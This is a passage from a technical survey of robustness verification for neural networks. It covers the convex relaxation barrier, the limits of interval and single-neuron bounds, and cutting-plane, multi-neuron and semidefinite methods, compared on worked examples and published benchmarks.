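| Small convolutional, ordinary | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.019 | 0.053 |
| Small convolutional, adversarial | 0.073 | 0.077 | 0.086 | 0.155 |
| Small convolutional, on the Wong–Kolter bound | 0.153 | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0.227 |
| Two layers of 100, adversarial | 0.042 | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.081 |
| Nine layers of 100, adversarial | 0.019 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.095 |

Reading along a row separates the causes fairly well. An exact program for the output removes the error from poor multipliers there, and exact programs everywhere also remove the avoidable looseness in the hidden limits. For the adversarially trained convolutional network, these two improvements add 0.004 and 0.009 to the proved radius. The remaining distance to the attack is 0.069, about 85% of the original gap. (The small gains are rough, because the search for the slower methods only had to be accurate to 5% of the fast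 method's radius.)

Part of that remaining distance could be due to a weak attack, since a better one might succeed at a smaller radius, but probably not a large part. In the first experiment, the MIP solver found only slightly more errors than the attack (for example, 16.25% against 15.86% for the adversarially trained network at ε = 0.1), although it also left many images undecided.

The gap between the proved radius and the attack's radius grows with depth. The best proved radius is 54% of the attack's with two hidden layers of 100 neurons and 27% with nine such layers. Across all the MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the attack's radius was 1.5 to 5 times the proved one, and on CIFAR-10 it was roughly 1.5 to 2 times.

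A method can get past the barrier only by using information that the framework discards. Semidefinite programming relates the neurons in a layer to one another, and a relaxation by Ross Anderson and colleagues treats a ReLU together with the linear layer before it. Verifiers that split ReLUs into cases are also outside the framework, as are the later methods k-ReLU, which relaxes several neurons jointly, and GCP-CROWN, which adds cutting planes. Methods outside the framework do not always give tighter bounds. Salman and colleagues point out that semidefinite programming can be looser than the triangle relaxation, for instance when each layer has only one neuron.

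### What no network can do for intervals

These experiments took the networks as given. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) shows that even if the network can be chosen freely, none can both compute the right function and have exact interval bounds, even for three data points on a line.

The points are −2, 0 and 2, and the network's output should be negative, positive and negative there. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier can be robust around all three at every radius below 1. This one is:

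f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = 1 − |x|.

When x is between −ε and ε, interval arithmetic treats both ReLUs as if they could equal ε at once, so it gives the bound f ≥ 1 − 2ε, which is positive only for ε below ½. Other networks do better, but Mirman and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic cannot show all three points to be robust at every radius below 1 for any feed-forward ReLU network, whatever its depth or width.

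Such a network is continuous and changes sign at −1 and 1, so it must output zero at both points. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a network gives the same output at several points, some box strictly inside the smallest box around them has an interval bound that includes that output. So some range [a, b] strictly between −1 and 1 has an interval bound that includes zero, and interval bounds cannot prove any radius below 1 that covers [a, b]. For 1 − |x|, one such range is [−½, ½].

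The theorem rules out less than it may seem to. Consider

g(x) = 1 − 20·ReLU(x − 0.9) − 20·ReLU(−x − 0.9).

Between −0.9 and 0.9 both ReLUs are off, so intervals give exactly 1. From 1.1 to 2.9, and from −2.9 to −1.1, they give at most −3. Intervals therefore prove all three points robust at radius 0.9, and steeper slopes would bring the radius closer to 1. But no single network allows this proof for every radius below 1. Mirman and colleagues suggest that their results explain why provably robust image classifiers have low accuracy, but this theorem applies only when the radii come arbitrarily close to half the distance between differently labelled points.

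Their other theorem applies at smaller radii, but only to networks with one hidden layer. It concerns points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels, where the network must output exactly 1 or −1 at each point. For any 0 < α ≤ 1, intervals can't prove any such network robust at radius α if there are ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points. At α = 0.1, the proof fails for 25 or more points, even though the ranges around them are far apart. Networks with one hidden layer that classify these points robustly do exist, as they do for any finite set of labelled points on a line, but intervals can't prove their robustness.

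Interval bounds can do better on networks with more layers. Mirman and colleagues cite an earlier result by Baader and others, an interval version of the universal approximation theorem. For any continuous function, there are networks that approximate it as closely as desired and whose interval bounds are also nearly exact. Zi Wang and colleagues showed that two hidden layers are enough. These results do not contradict the three-point theorem, because even an arbitrarily small error matters at the decision boundary, where the output is zero. They also help little with a network that is already trained, since Wang and colleagues showed that translating an arbitrary network into a form that suits intervals is NP-hard.

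The impossibility proofs also require an activation function that never decreases. A network that used the absolute value instead of the ReLU could compute 1 − |x| with exact interval bounds. In preliminary experiments, however, Mirman and colleagues found networks no easier to train or verify with activation functions that sometimes decrease.

### What the triangle can and cannot express

On the three points, the triangle relaxation proves the property that interval bounds fail to prove. For x between −ε and ε, the upper sides of the triangles give ReLU(x) ≤ (x + ε)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (ε − x)/2. These upper bounds add up to ε, so 1 − |x| is at least 1 − ε, which is its exact minimum.

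Maximilian Baader and colleagues study this more generally in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023). They consider continuous piecewise linear functions, the functions that ReLU networks compute. With one input, the relaxation determines which of these functions have a network with exact bounds. Every convex one has such a network under DeepPoly and under the triangle relaxation, but some have none under intervals. The triangle relaxation gives exact bounds on exponentially more of the networks that compute the same function than DeepPoly does.

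With two inputs even the triangle fails, and the maximum of two numbers is enough to show it. Take inputs between 0 and 1, and write

max(x1, x2) = x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2).

The triangle relaxation gives ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2, so the output is at most (x1 + x2 + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 even though the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues proved that no ReLU network that computes this function has exact bounds under any relaxation that treats neurons one at a time, so rewriting the network cannot make the bound exact.

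This impossibility can hold only if the same network must have exact bounds on smaller boxes too, because exact bounds are possible on one fixed square. Passing the output m through 1 − ReLU(1 − m) changes nothing on the square, where m never exceeds 1, and even interval bounds then give the exact range from 0 to 1. But if the inputs are restricted to the range from 0 to ½, the triangle relaxation gives the new network an upper bound of ¾, while the true maximum is ½.

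### Grouping neurons helps, but not always

An obvious response is to relax several neurons together. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) study the limits of this approach in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, and have had their proofs checked by computer.

The network for max(x1, x2) shows that the choice of group matters. k-ReLU considers up to k unstable neurons jointly, together with their own pre-activations. This network has only one unstable neuron, so k-ReLU gives the same bound as the triangle relaxation, 1.5, for every k. A relaxation that also relates the ReLU to x2, which the network passes along unchanged, can use the inequality ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2. Adding x2 to both sides gives the exact bound of 1. The bound is also exact on every smaller box, because the relaxation uses the joint convex hull of a set of quantities (the smallest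 convex region containing all their possible joint values) and the output is a linear function of those quantities.

Mao and colleagues then consider the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation, which takes the convex hull of an entire layer's inputs and outputs, however much computation that requires. For a network with one hidden layer and a linear output, this relaxation is always exact, for the reason just given. On the small network it gives y ≤ 2. Verification is still hard, because computing the hull can be very hard.

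The relaxation can fail once there is a second hidden layer. To see this on the small network, restrict x1 to the range from −1 to 0 and leave x2 between −1 and 1. Now z1 + z2 = 2·x1 is never positive, so at most one of the two ReLUs is on, and at least one activation is always zero. Add a second layer that computes

w = a1 − ReLU(a1 − a2),

which is the smaller of a1 and a2. The true value of w is always 0.

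| Relaxation | Upper bound on w |
|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 |
| Triangles | ⅔ |
| Convex hull of each whole layer | ½ |
| True maximum | 0 |

The network can produce (a1, a2) = (1, 0) and (0, 1). Any convex region that contains both also contains their midpoint (½, ½), where w is ½. The constraints for the second layer describe only what that layer does with a1 and a2, so they cannot remove the midpoint. Mao and colleagues give a similar example, in which the true minimum is 1 but the lower bound cannot exceed 0.

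They prove more generally that, for every convex polytope of inputs and every number T, there is a ReLU network whose bound from this strongest layerwise relaxation exceeds the true maximum by at least T. Multiplying the output weights by a large constant makes the absolute error as large as desired, and the error can also be arbitrarily large relative to the output.

Relaxing several layers at once has the same problem unless the relaxation covers the whole network. For example, a relaxation might take the exact convex hull of any consecutive 90% of the layers. To defeat it, we can take a network on which a relaxation fails, split it in two, and insert layers that pass their input through unchanged until they make up more than 90% of the network. No stretch of 90% then includes layers from both halves. The argument works for any fixed share below 100%, and Mao and colleagues extend the result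 to sigmoid and tanh networks. They propose the name "universal convex barrier" because the failure is not specific to relaxing one neuron at a time.

The theorem proves only that the bound fails for some networks, which may not include ordinary ones. Trained networks don't contain long stretches of layers that do nothing, and considering a few neurons together may tighten the bound enough to prove the property at hand. Still, no fixed convex relaxation can be a complete verifier by itself, although splitting the inputs into suitable convex pieces restores exactness.

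Rewriting the network can also make the bound exact, in principle. Mao and colleagues prove that for every ReLU network and given input set, there is an equivalent network on that set that the layerwise relaxation bounds exactly. They construct it by adding a few ReLUs that clip each output to its true range, as in the previous section. They present this as an ability that single-neuron relaxations lack, but for one fixed input set, clipping also works with plain intervals. They acknowledge that clipping is useless as a verification method because building the clip requires the exact bounds.

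### How much a verifier proves without splitting

VNN-COMP 2026 included a deliberately basic entry that gives some idea of how often these limits matter. Konstantin Kaulen's SuperSimple runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and answers "unknown" if none of them settles the property. It never splits cases and adds no cuts. The winner, α,β-CROWN, starts from the same kind of bounds and adds both. These are their results in the main track, as Ladner and colleagues report them:

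| | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Properties proved | 544 | 1,982 |
| Counterexamples found | 1,007 | 1,182 |
| Benchmarks counted | 17 | 24 |
| Wrong results or missing counterexamples | 14 | 1 |
| Graphics processor | no | yes |

SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but proved only 27% as many properties. We would expect this pattern if the relaxation were the main obstacle, because the search for counterexamples does not depend on it.

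We cannot tell from the totals how much of the difference is due to the barrier. SuperSimple entered every benchmark, but the organisers counted it in only 17 of the 24. If it missed properties in the other seven, the cause may be unsupported operations or lack of time. It also ran on ordinary processors, where α-CROWN is slower. The benchmarks differ greatly in size, and one set of sentence classifiers supplies 1,080 of the 3,373 problems.

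The competition gives the best tool on each benchmark 100 points, however many problems the benchmark has, so larger benchmarks don't count for more. SuperSimple's total of 665.3 is an average of 39 points for each benchmark in which it counted, compared with 98 for the winner, so it was far behind even where it ran. However, these scores don't measure the relaxation alone, because they mix proofs with counterexamples and each wrong result cancels the points from 15 correct ones.

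On the original MTL-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, incomplete verification failed to prove true properties for about 12% of the test images, even though the network was trained partly to make the bounds tight.

### What "unknown" says about the network

A bound above zero describes the network and the relaxation together. Two networks can compute exactly the same function and still get different answers. Add three terms to the small network's output:

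y′ = y + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2) − x2.

The new terms always cancel, so y′ equals y at every input. But at x2 = 0 the triangles allow ReLU(x2) to be ½ while ReLU(−x2) is 0, and the best bound rises from 3 to 3.5. Clipping the original output at 2 would lower the bound to 2. A triangle-based verifier would therefore prove y ≤ 2.5 for the clipped network and return "unknown" for the other two, although all three give the same outputs on the square.

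One VNN-COMP benchmark uses a generator, ReluSplitter, that is designed to make properties harder to verify. It takes a network and a property and builds an equivalent network with more unstable neurons, on which it poses the same property.

How often an unproved property turns out to be false varies greatly between networks. In Salman and colleagues' first experiment, the exact linear programs could not prove robustness for some of the digits that the networks labelled correctly. For the adversarially trained network at ε = 0.1, the MIP solver proved about 47% of these images robust, found errors for about 22%, and ran out of time on the rest. For the network trained on the Wong–Kolter bound at ε = 0.3, about 98% of such images had a real error. An engineer whose verifier returns "unknown" for a network of the second kind has good reason to expect a counterexample because of how the network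 was trained, but proving the flaw would still require a concrete input that causes an error.

A failed attack does not prove that the property is true either. Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains properties with counterexamples that its designers hid to make them hard for standard attacks to find.

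## Which stronger cutting planes tighten the bound, and what do they cost?

Adding two more linear inequalities lowers the bound on y in the two-input network from 3 to its true maximum of 2, which is enough to prove y ≤ 2.5. These inequalities relate each ReLU's output to x1 and x2 separately, not just to their sum or difference. They are cutting planes in the integer-programming sense because they remove points that the triangles allow. A large network has far too many such cuts to list, so a verifier has to find the few that tighten the bound most. Other cuts relate several neurons in one layer, or neurons in different layers. On one widely tested digit classifier, the strongest of these methods tripled the number of images that a verifier could prove robust without splitting cases, but the time per image rose from under a second to more than two minutes.

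### A ReLU together with the layer before it

The triangle around the first ReLU relates a1 to z1, the sum of the inputs. Ross Anderson and colleagues' relaxation instead covers the ReLU and the linear layer before it in one step. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, write out its inequalities explicitly. For the small network, the new ones are

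a1 ≤ 1 + x1,  a1 ≤ 1 + x2,  a2 ≤ 1 + x1,  a2 ≤ 1 − x2.

The inequality a1 ≤ 1 + x2 holds whether the ReLU is off or on. If it is off, a1 is 0, and 1 + x2 is never negative. If it is on, a1 equals x1 + x2, and x1 is at most 1. Adding this inequality to a2 ≤ 1 − x2 gives y ≤ 2, which proves the property. The pre-activation of the second-layer neuron ReLU(a1 + a2 − 2.5) is now at most −0.5, so the verifier can treat that neuron as permanently off.

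The triangle's upper side, a1 ≤ 1 + (x1 + x2)/2, is the average of the two cuts on a1, so the cuts make it redundant. At the input (1, 0), the triangle lets a1 reach 1.5, but the cut a1 ≤ 1 + x2 limits it to 1.

In general, take a neuron that computes a = ReLU(Σ w_i x_i + b) from inputs with known limits. Let x_i⁻ be the limit of x_i that makes w_i x_i smallest and x_i⁺ the limit that makes it largest. For a set I of inputs, let ℓ(I) be the pre-activation when the inputs in I are at x_i⁻ and all others are at x_i⁺. There is one cut for every set I and further input h such that ℓ(I) is at least zero but adding h to the set makes it negative:

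a ≤ Σ_{i in I} w_i(x_i − x_i⁻) + ℓ(I) · (x_h − x_h⁻)/(x_h⁺ − x_h⁻).

If every input except x_h is fixed, the right side is linear in x_h and the ReLU's output is convex in x_h, so the inequality only needs to be checked at x_h⁺ and x_h⁻. At x_h⁺, the right side is the sum plus ℓ(I), which is nonnegative and at least as large as the pre-activation. At x_h⁻, the right side is just the sum, which is also nonnegative and exceeds the pre-activation because ℓ(I ∪ {h}) is negative.

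Together with a ≥ 0 and a ≥ Σ w_i x_i + b, these cuts describe the smallest convex region for one neuron whose inputs range over a box. But there can be very many cuts, because the set I can be almost any half of the inputs. A neuron with two inputs needs two cuts, one with ten inputs can need 1,260, and one that takes all 784 pixels of a digit image as input can need about 10^237.

A verifier never needs the whole list of cuts, because it can find the one that a given point from the current relaxation violates most. It ranks the inputs by how far each has moved from x_i⁻ towards x_i⁺, then adds them to I, starting with the one that has moved least. It stops before the first input that would make ℓ negative, and that input is h. At the point (1, 0), x2 has moved halfway and x1 all the way. Adding x2 gives ℓ = 0, and adding x1 as well would give −2, so the rule produces a1 ≤ 1 + x2, one of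 the two cuts needed for the proof. Sorting n inputs takes about n log n steps, and using a selection algorithm instead reduces this to a number proportional to n.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers on this rule. OptC2V solves the triangle linear program, adds the most violated cut for each earlier neuron, and solves again, for three rounds per bound. FastC2V uses CROWN's fast backward pass, but replaces a neuron's upper line with a violated cut and repeats the pass. On the small network, the first pass gives y ≤ x1 + 2, which leaves x2 free, and the value chosen for x2 affects how many more passes are needed. If the method takes x2 = 0, it replaces both neurons' upper lines with the right cuts, and the next pass gives 2. If it takes x2 = 1, it replaces only the second neuron's line, so the next pass still gives 3 and the following pass gives 2.

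FastC2V ran only one such update in the published tests, which was often enough to pass the convex barrier. On a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 100 ReLUs, it proved 279 of the first 1,000 test images robust at ε = 0.026, taking 8.7 seconds per image. Solving the triangle program exactly for every neuron proved 201 robust and took 50.5 seconds per image. On one of the seven networks, a large convolutional one trained to be easy to verify, the exact program proved 743 images robust and FastC2V proved 691.

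The cuts can also be looser than triangles if a verifier drops the limits on pre-activations. For a3 = ReLU(a1 + a2 − 2.5), with a1 and a2 each between 0 and 2, the formula gives a3 ≤ 0.75·a1 and a3 ≤ 0.75·a2. Even with the first-layer cuts, this allows a3 = 0.75 at a1 = a2 = 1, while the triangles with refined limits gave 0.5. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (De Palma, Behl and colleagues, 2021) points out this weakness in the original formulation and restores the pre-activation limits.

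### One multiplier per cut

Cuts fit into the dual method as well. A cut is an inequality, so its multiplier must be zero or positive. With the two useful cuts, the penalised expression for the small network is

a1 + a2 + β1(1 + x2 − a1) + β2(1 − x2 − a2).

Both brackets are at least zero for every true computation, so the maximum over the boxes is still a valid bound on y. If both multipliers equal some β between 0 and 1, x2 cancels and the maximum is 4 − 2β. The maximum falls from the interval bound of 4 at β = 0 to 2 at β = 1, where the activations also cancel and the expression equals 2 everywhere.

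The full dual has one multiplier for each of the exponentially many cuts, but Active Set, the solver by De Palma and colleagues, leaves almost all of them at zero. It first takes 500 steps on the dual of the triangle relaxation, then adds a few cuts at a time. The slope of the dual function with respect to an unused multiplier is the amount by which the current maximising point violates that cut, so the most violated cut is the most promising one to add. Their version of the cuts keeps each ReLU's on/off switch as a variable, so no sorting is needed and the sign of a single number determines whether an input belongs to I.

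Active Set adds cuts before the multipliers have converged. Even at the best multipliers, the point that maximises the penalised expression is generally not a solution of the relaxation, so waiting for convergence has no theoretical advantage. In the experiments, the solver added two cuts per neuron every 450 steps, up to seven, because each cut uses memory and slows every later step. Each cut also uses only part of a neuron's weights, so the standard convolution routines don't apply, and De Palma and colleagues had to write their own.

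A second solver, Saddle Point, avoids the growing memory use. The multipliers enter the dual function only through a few sums per layer, so the solver stores only those sums. It has to cap the total of the multipliers on each neuron's cuts, and a cap that is too low makes the bound looser.

Active Set and Saddle Point were both tested at ε = 5/255 on a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training. After 600 steps, Active Set had tighter bounds on average than Gurobi with one cut per neuron, in about a twentieth of the time. Part of that speedup came from using a GPU, but Active Set was also tighter and faster than Gurobi when both ran on the same CPUs. Saddle Point rarely helped in short runs. In longer runs, starting it from Active Set's multipliers gave tighter average bounds than running Active Set alone for the same time.

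### Constraints on groups of neurons

The cuts above treat one ReLU at a time. Gagandeep Singh and colleagues introduced k-ReLU in 2019, which relaxes several ReLUs jointly, and *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) made this approach much faster.

In the small network, z1 + z2 equals 2·x1 and z1 − z2 equals 2·x2, so the pairs (z1, z2) fill a diamond with corners at (±2, 0) and (0, ±2). The triangles use only the square around it. Over the diamond, the two ReLUs satisfy

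a1 + a2 ≤ 1 + (z1 + z2)/2 = 1 + x1.

The left side is convex in z1 and z2, so it is enough to check the corners. Both sides are 2 at (2, 0) and (0, 2), and both are 0 at the other two corners. Since x1 is at most 1, y is at most 2. Müller and colleagues illustrate their method on almost the same diamond, but with one corner cut off, and obtain the same inequality.

Neither joint constraints on groups of ReLUs nor single-neuron cuts always give the tighter bound. The true maximum of y − x1 is 1. The joint constraint gives exactly 1, but the single-neuron cuts give 2, no better than the triangles. For the network that computes max(x1, x2), grouping ReLUs leaves the bound at 1.5, but the single-neuron cuts include the inequality ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2, which makes the bound exact.

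PRIMA builds joint constraints in four steps:

1. It picks many small, overlapping groups of unstable neurons from a layer, usually three to a group.
2. It encloses each group's possible pre-activations in a polytope, by limiting every sum and difference of them. This takes 3^k − 1 inequalities for k neurons, or 26 for three.
3. It splits that polytope into regions where each ReLU is either on or off, adds the outputs one variable at a time, and computes a convex region around the pieces after each addition.
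4. It adds the resulting inequalities from all groups to the linear program.

k-ReLU was slow because it had to compute convex hulls. Computing the exact hull for a single group of four ReLUs takes several minutes. PRIMA takes under 50 milliseconds to compute an approximate hull, which may be slightly too large but never too small. Müller and colleagues found it better to use the saved time on more groups than on larger ones.

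The table compares these methods on the digit classifier above and on a small adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255. Each entry gives how many of the first 1,000 images the method proved robust and the average time per image. DeepPoly is equivalent to CROWN.

| Method | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 (0.7 s) | 359 (2.8 s) |
| Triangles, solved exactly | 201 (51 s) | 373 (38 s) |
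| FastC2V | 279 (9 s) | 390 (15 s) |
| OptC2V | 429 (137 s) | 398 (105 s) |
| k-ReLU | 441 (307 s) | 399 (86 s) |
| PRIMA | 510 (159 s) | 446 (13 s) |
| Images on which an attack fails | 842 | 482 |

The times come from different machines. Unlike the other methods, PRIMA also used a mixed-integer solver, which tightened the bounds on second-layer neurons in the digit network and encoded some of the last neurons exactly in the convolutional one. Its lead therefore does not come from joint constraints alone. On the digit network, PRIMA cannot prove robustness for up to 332 images that no attack breaks.

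Joint constraints also work for curved activation functions, if the verifier puts straight lines above and below the curve in each region. On a tanh network with nine layers of 100 neurons, PRIMA proved 52 of 100 images robust, compared with 18 for DeepPoly, but took 183 seconds per image instead of 0.4. On a self-driving network with 107,032 neurons, it reduced the computed range of steering angles at ε = 2/255 to 16.54°, from 19.63° with a DeepPoly-style method.

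Since joint constraints for a whole network are slow to compute, recent work asks where they are worth having. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, select only two or three neurons, all from one layer, using a score adapted from the rules that verifiers use to choose which neuron to split. They fix the slopes of a joint inequality in advance and then look for the smallest valid constant. On the small network, one such inequality is

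(a1 − z1/2) + (a2 − z2/2) ≤ t.

The triangles bound each bracket by 1, so t starts at 2. The method then computes t separately for each on/off pattern. The left side is x1 with both ReLUs on, x2 with only the first on, −x2 with only the second on, and −x1 with both off. All four are at most 1, so t falls to 1, which again gives a1 + a2 ≤ 1 + x1.

The number of inequalities per set of slopes is 4 for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four, so the method stops at three. Shmuel and Katz added it to Marabou, a complete verifier, and ran it once, before any case splits. Out of 344 robustness queries, Marabou settled 301 with the partial version, 202 with DeepPoly alone and 94 with the full version, which uses joint constraints for nearly all neurons. The full version was too slow on most networks, but on one network with products and a softmax it settled all 36 queries, while the partial version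 settled 29.

The comparison with DeepPoly overstates what the joint constraints contribute, because the partial method also tightens every neuron's limits with a linear program and DeepPoly does not. The networks were also small, and the largest named ones had at most eight hidden layers of 100 neurons.

### Cuts over any layer: GCP-CROWN

The cuts described so far relate neurons in one layer or in two neighbouring layers, and most need a linear-programming solver. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents GCP-CROWN, which accepts any linear inequality over all hidden layers and handles it inside the backward pass.

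The inequality may also include the on/off switches of the exact encoding. Write p = 1 − t for a ReLU's switch, so that p is 1 when the ReLU is on and 0 when it is off. The relaxation allows any p from 0 to 1. A general cut is then

Σ_i (H_i z_i + G_i a_i + Q_i p_i) ≤ r,

where the sum runs over the neurons of every hidden layer, and H_i, G_i, Q_i and r are constants.

If x1 in the small network is restricted to values from −1 to 0, the two ReLUs need never be on together, as in the earlier example, so p1 + p2 ≤ 1 is a valid cut on the switches. Each pre-activation lies between −2 and 1, so the triangles give y ≤ (2·x1 + 4)/3, which is at most 4/3. The encoding also contains a1 ≤ p1 and a2 ≤ p2, which together with the cut give y ≤ 1, the true maximum.

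A cut can also link different layers. For w = a1 − ReLU(a1 − a2) on the same input set, the convex hull of each whole layer gives only w ≤ ½. Because a1 and a2 are never both positive on this set, the inequality a1 ≤ ReLU(a1 − a2) is valid. This cut relates a first-layer activation to a second-layer one and gives the exact bound, w ≤ 0.

The modified backward pass works as follows for one cut with multiplier β ≥ 0. As before, g_i is the weight on activation i when the pass reaches its layer. For an unstable ReLU with limits l_i and u_i, the pass computes

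g̃_i = g_i − βG_i,

π_i = (u_i · max(g̃_i, 0) − βQ_i)/(u_i − l_i), moved to the nearest value between 0 and max(g̃_i, 0),

v_i = π_i + α_i · min(g̃_i, 0) − βH_i.

Here v_i is the new weight on the pre-activation, and α_i is the slope of the lower line, as in α-CROWN. The constant grows by max(−l_iπ_i, −βQ_i) for every unstable neuron and by βr for the cut, in addition to the usual bias terms. A ReLU that is always on passes back g̃_i − βH_i, and one that is always off passes back −βH_i. With several cuts, each product involving β becomes a sum over the cuts. If β is zero, the formulas reduce to those of α-CROWN.

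In the example with p1 + p2 ≤ 1, both activations have weight 1, and π is (1 − β)/3 for each. The bound is largest at x1 = 0, where it equals 4/3 − β/3, so raising β from 0 to 1 lowers it from 4/3 to 1. Every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can adjust β and the slopes together in small steps on a graphics processor and use the bound before reaching an optimum.

Zhang and colleagues take GCP-CROWN's cuts from CPLEX, a commercial mixed-integer solver, with its case splitting switched off. Such solvers have many general methods for generating cuts, and a common one is rounding. Suppose x1 runs only from −1 to −0.1. The encoding gives a_i ≤ z_i + 2(1 − p_i), and a_i is never negative. Adding the two inequalities for the small network yields p1 + p2 ≤ 2 + x1, so p1 + p2 is at most 1.9. Since both switches must be whole numbers, this rounds down to the cut p1 + p2 ≤ 1.

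Zhang and colleagues took their cuts from a mixed-integer solver after noticing that, given tight bounds on the hidden neurons, its cuts were strong enough to settle some hard properties with little or no splitting. The solver runs on CPUs, with one copy for each wrong label, while the main verifier runs on a GPU. The verifier collects new cuts when they are ready and never waits for them, so it loses little if the solver finds none. However, each cut it uses adds computation to the bounding pass.

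Adding cuts to a verifier that already used case splits helped one CIFAR-10 network more than a larger one. On the first, verified accuracy rose from 41.5% to 47.5% and the average time fell from 50 to 29 seconds. On the larger network, accuracy rose only from 46.5% to 48.5%, and the time increased from 32 to 58 seconds. Zhang and colleagues suggest that cuts designed for neural networks could be stronger and quicker to find than those from a general solver. Later methods also derive cuts from cases that the verifier has already settled.

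A verifier can sometimes avoid adding new cuts by reusing the linear bounds it already has. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) uses them to shrink the input region and tighten the limits on individual neurons. On the small network, the triangles give y ≤ x1 + 2, so y can exceed 2.5 only where x1 is above 0.5. In that part of the square, both pre-activations lie between −0.5 and 2, and the new triangles give y ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8, which is at most 2.4. This proves y ≤ 2.5 with triangles alone, although it would not prove a limit much closer to 2.

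### Semidefinite relaxations

Products of variables give another way to relate neurons. A ReLU satisfies a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a(a − z) = 0, where the last equation forces a to be either 0 or z. A semidefinite relaxation replaces every product of two variables with a new variable, arranges these in a matrix and requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite. This means that if we expand the square of any weighted sum of the variables, the result must still be non-negative after the replacement. This condition connects every pair of neurons in the matrix.

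For the small network, adding the two product equations and rearranging gives

(y − x1)² + (a1 − a2 − x2)² = x1² + x2².

The right side is at most 2 on the square, so y is at most x1 + √2, or about 2.41. The basic semidefinite relaxation gives exactly this bound, which proves y ≤ 2.5 by a smaller margin than the linear cuts do.

The method is better suited to inputs limited by straight-line distance. If the inputs fill the disc x1² + x2² ≤ 1, the right side is at most 1 and y ≤ x1 + 1, which gives the true maximum of 2. The triangles give only y ≤ x1 + √2, because the pre-activations on the disc range from −√2 to √2.

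The matrix has about as many entries as the square of the number of neurons, so standard solvers soon become too slow as networks grow. In 2020 Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues published SDP-FO, a first-order solver that works on the dual and replaces the matrix condition with a penalty on the matrix's most negative eigenvalue. The solver can estimate this eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying vectors by the matrix, without storing the matrix itself. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, SDP-FO still needed more than 20 hours per image on an adversarially trained digit classifier. It verified 43.4% of the images, while PRIMA verified 44.5% at 136 seconds per image.

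In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider semidefinite solvers impractical above roughly 10,000 neurons. These solvers also take too long per problem for a verifier to use them to bound hidden neurons, so those bounds stay loose.

SDP-CROWN, from 2025, therefore takes only one idea from semidefinite programming. CROWN's lines must be valid over a box of pre-activations. If the true set is a ball in n dimensions, the corners of that box are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. SDP-CROWN uses a formula to compute lines that need only be valid where the box and an ellipsoid overlap, then uses those lines in the ordinary backward pass. On the disc, CROWN's bound is x1 + √2. SDP-CROWN keeps the slope but lowers the constant to 1, which gives the exact bound.

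However, its ellipsoids must line up with the axes, and multiplying by a weight matrix usually tilts them. In an extreme case, two neurons compute the same value, z1 = z2 = x1, so the possible pairs form a line segment from (−1, −1) to (1, 1). Any axis-aligned ellipse centred at zero that contains this segment also contains (1, −1), which the network never produces.

The new method, affine-image SDP-CROWN, keeps the relation z = Wx + b along with the ellipsoid for x. This makes the first layer's set exact, and the only error in each later layer's set comes from the layer before. Using the set exactly requires checking a condition on a large, dense matrix, so Chiu and colleagues replace it with a stricter condition that is easier to check. This condition uses the fact that no eigenvalue of the matrix can exceed its largest row sum of absolute values, after a rescaling that the method optimises.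 In a convolutional layer, most of the matrix's entries are zero, because the entry for two pixels can be nonzero only if some window covers both. The method also optimises the slopes of the upper lines, which SDP-CROWN took from α-CROWN.

The new method helps most on networks that were not trained to limit how fast their outputs can change. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at a straight-line distance of 32/255, α-CROWN verified 0.5% of the images, SDP-CROWN 9% and the new method 39.5%, in about 25 seconds per image. An attack failed on 63.5% of the images, so no method could have verified more than that. On an adversarially trained digit classifier, SDP-CROWN verified 33% and the new method 90.5%. The gains were only 2 to 11.5 percentage points on networks trained to limit how fast their outputs can change, where simple balls already fit well.

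In the tests on networks without it, Chiu and colleagues imposed the affine-image constraint only in the first layer, so the results don't show how much it would help deeper in the network. These percentages also cannot be compared with those for 2/255 per pixel, because a distance of 32/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by little more than half a brightness step.

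### Choosing between them

The table gives the best bound each relaxation can prove on the small network over the full square, and the range of average times per image in the published tests.

| Method | Bound on y | Time per image | Largest network (neurons) | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptC2V | 2 | 55 s to 58 min | 34,688 | ReLU |
| PRIMA | 2 | 11 s to 7 min | 107,496 | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, max-pooling |
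| SDP-FO | 2.41 | over 20 hours | 16,634 | ReLU |
| GCP-CROWN | 2, with the right cut | 6 to 58 s, with case splits | at least 16,634 | ReLU |

The times depend on the hardware and the properties tested, and OptC2V ran without a graphics processor, but hardware is unlikely to explain the large gap between SDP-FO and the rest. For ReLU networks with a separate limit on each pixel, GCP-CROWN has the most flexible bound because it can use inequalities from OptC2V, PRIMA and a mixed-integer solver. For sigmoid and other curved activation functions, PRIMA and the partial method of Shmuel and Katz are the better choices.

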